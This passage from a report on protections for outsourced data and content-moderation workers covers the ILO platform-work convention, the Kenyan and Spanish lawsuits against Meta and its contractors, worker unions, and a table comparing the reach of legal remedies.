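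Workers can also ask for a written explanation when an automated system makes a decision that harms them, and for a review if the decision takes away their pay or account. These rights could help after an unexplained suspension, but they would probably not cover a rejection that a requester made by hand. It is less clear whether they would cover a mass rejection caused by the requester's own faulty code, as at AI Insights.

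The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) also covers subcontracting, and defines an intermediary as a company that makes a person's work available to a platform, either through a contract with both or as part of a subcontracting chain between them. In the voice assistant case, the Spanish recruiter would probably qualify, and the Italian manager might too. The Japanese website may have been only a job board, which De Stefano believes the treaty leaves out. Governments must divide responsibilities between the platform and its intermediaries, but the treaty gives the American lead firm no comparable duties, because it is only the client requesting the service.

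It is less clear whether the treaty covers outsourcing firms. It defines a platform as a business that uses automated decision-making to organise or arrange work. A firm whose software assigns tasks and ranks its staff might fit that definition. A firm where a team leader emails each person a batch of images probably would not, though ordinary labour law would still protect its employees.

The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and it comes into force 12 months after the second ratification, so it can't take effect before June 2027. Unions in Mauritius met the labour minister in September 2026 to press for ratification, as BWI's *Mauritius* reports. Governments that ratify can still exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if they run into serious problems. The conference ran out of time to finish a recommendation with more detailed guidance, which leaves governments more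 freedom to decide what the treaty's general wording means.

### The lawsuits in Kenya

Former content moderators in Kenya are trying to hold Meta, the lead firm, liable under existing law. They checked Facebook posts for one of two contractors, Sama or Majorel. In 2022, Daniel Motaung sued both Sama and Meta over working conditions and his dismissal. A larger group sued in 2023, after Sama gave up content moderation and Meta moved the work to Majorel.

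Meta first argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was a foreign company and did not employ the moderators. The employment court disagreed. In an interim ruling in June 2023, it treated Meta as the moderators' main employer and Sama as its agent. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal confirmed that the cases against Meta could go ahead, but did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong.

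The moderators disagree about whom they worked for. In the union's survey, 15 people named Facebook or Meta as an employer, and most of them also named an outsourcing firm. Pidoux and colleagues take this as a sign that the relationship is contested.

The main question was still open in November 2026. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators Who Say the Job Damaged* (Ngugi, 2026) describes the litigation as a test of whether Meta can avoid responsibility for people it never formally employed. Thirty former moderators have also sued for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, or 120 million each, over trauma and exploitation, according to *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni). The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, wants compensation for the workers and tighter rules for outsourcing firms.

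In Spain, a small union called FIST has taken a similar approach. It did not accept the redundancy package in Barcelona, and in September 2026 it asked a court to cancel the layoffs. It is suing Meta as well as Telus, and claims the layoffs were retaliation. More than half of the workers had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin.

If the Kenyan moderators win, lead firms may find it riskier to control a supplier's staff closely while denying responsibility for them. But the evidence of control in these cases is unusually good. The moderators applied Meta's rules to posts on Meta's website, and everyone knew who the client was. A labeller who doesn't know the client's name would find it much harder to sue.

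A win could also encourage companies to move the work elsewhere. Kenya's government wants to attract outsourcing jobs and has effectively taken Meta's side in a separate case about hate speech in Ethiopia, according to Gathimba's *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (2026). Governments that compete for these jobs have a reason not to enforce the law strictly. Due diligence laws in the buyers' countries would partly avoid this problem.

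### Unions and other groups

Workers at outsourcing firms have some advantages in organising because they know their colleagues, share an office and have an employer to bargain with. Mechanical Turk workers had to find one another online and could only petition Amazon, as Turkopticon did over mass rejections.

They also have more to fear from their employer. The African Content Moderators Union grew out of the disputes in Nairobi. The five officers who worked on its survey had all left their firms, and believe they lost their jobs because of their activism. Two were dismissed together when the work moved from Sama to Majorel, shortly before their contracts ran out. The union wants employers to recognise moderation as a skilled job and to pay and support people accordingly. It does not want to abolish the work.

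Kenyan workers have founded other groups, including the Data Labelers Association and Techworker Community Africa. An article in Bot Populi describes how the moderators' union and PersonalData.IO, a data rights organisation, use European privacy law to trace personal data from the EU to outsourcing firms in Africa. This could help workers in long outsourcing chains, who often need to find out who the client is before they can make demands.

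Pressure on the client may work better than pressure on the supplier alone. Pidoux and colleagues cite research suggesting that outsourcing firms can improve conditions if an outside party steps in, particularly a client that demands changes. This fits the argument about the lead firm's resources. If a union wins a raise from a small supplier, the supplier may lose its next contract to a cheaper competitor unless the client agrees to pay more.

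The table compares how far each remedy reaches. The European rules on platform work apply only to people working in the EU, and Convention 193 will apply only in countries that ratify it.

| Remedy | Marketplace | Outsourcing firm | Deep labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption of employment | Only if the platform directs and controls the work | Adds little, since most staff are already employees | Can cover the platform and its subcontractors, but not the lead firm |
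| Rights over automated decisions | Yes, including for the self-employed | Only if the firm counts as a platform | Against the platform, but not the lead firm |
| Convention 193 on pay | Minimum wage for employees only | Only if the firm counts as a platform | Governments divide duties between platform and intermediaries |
| Due diligence laws | Possible, if the buyer is very large | Best fit, if the buyer is very large | Possible, but harder with each extra supplier |
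| Lawsuits against the lead firm | Difficult, with many small clients | Kenyan and Spanish courts are considering cases | Difficult if workers can't identify the client |
| Unions and workers' groups | Can share information and petition the platform | Can bargain with the firm, but the client controls the budget | Colleagues may be in several countries with different managers |
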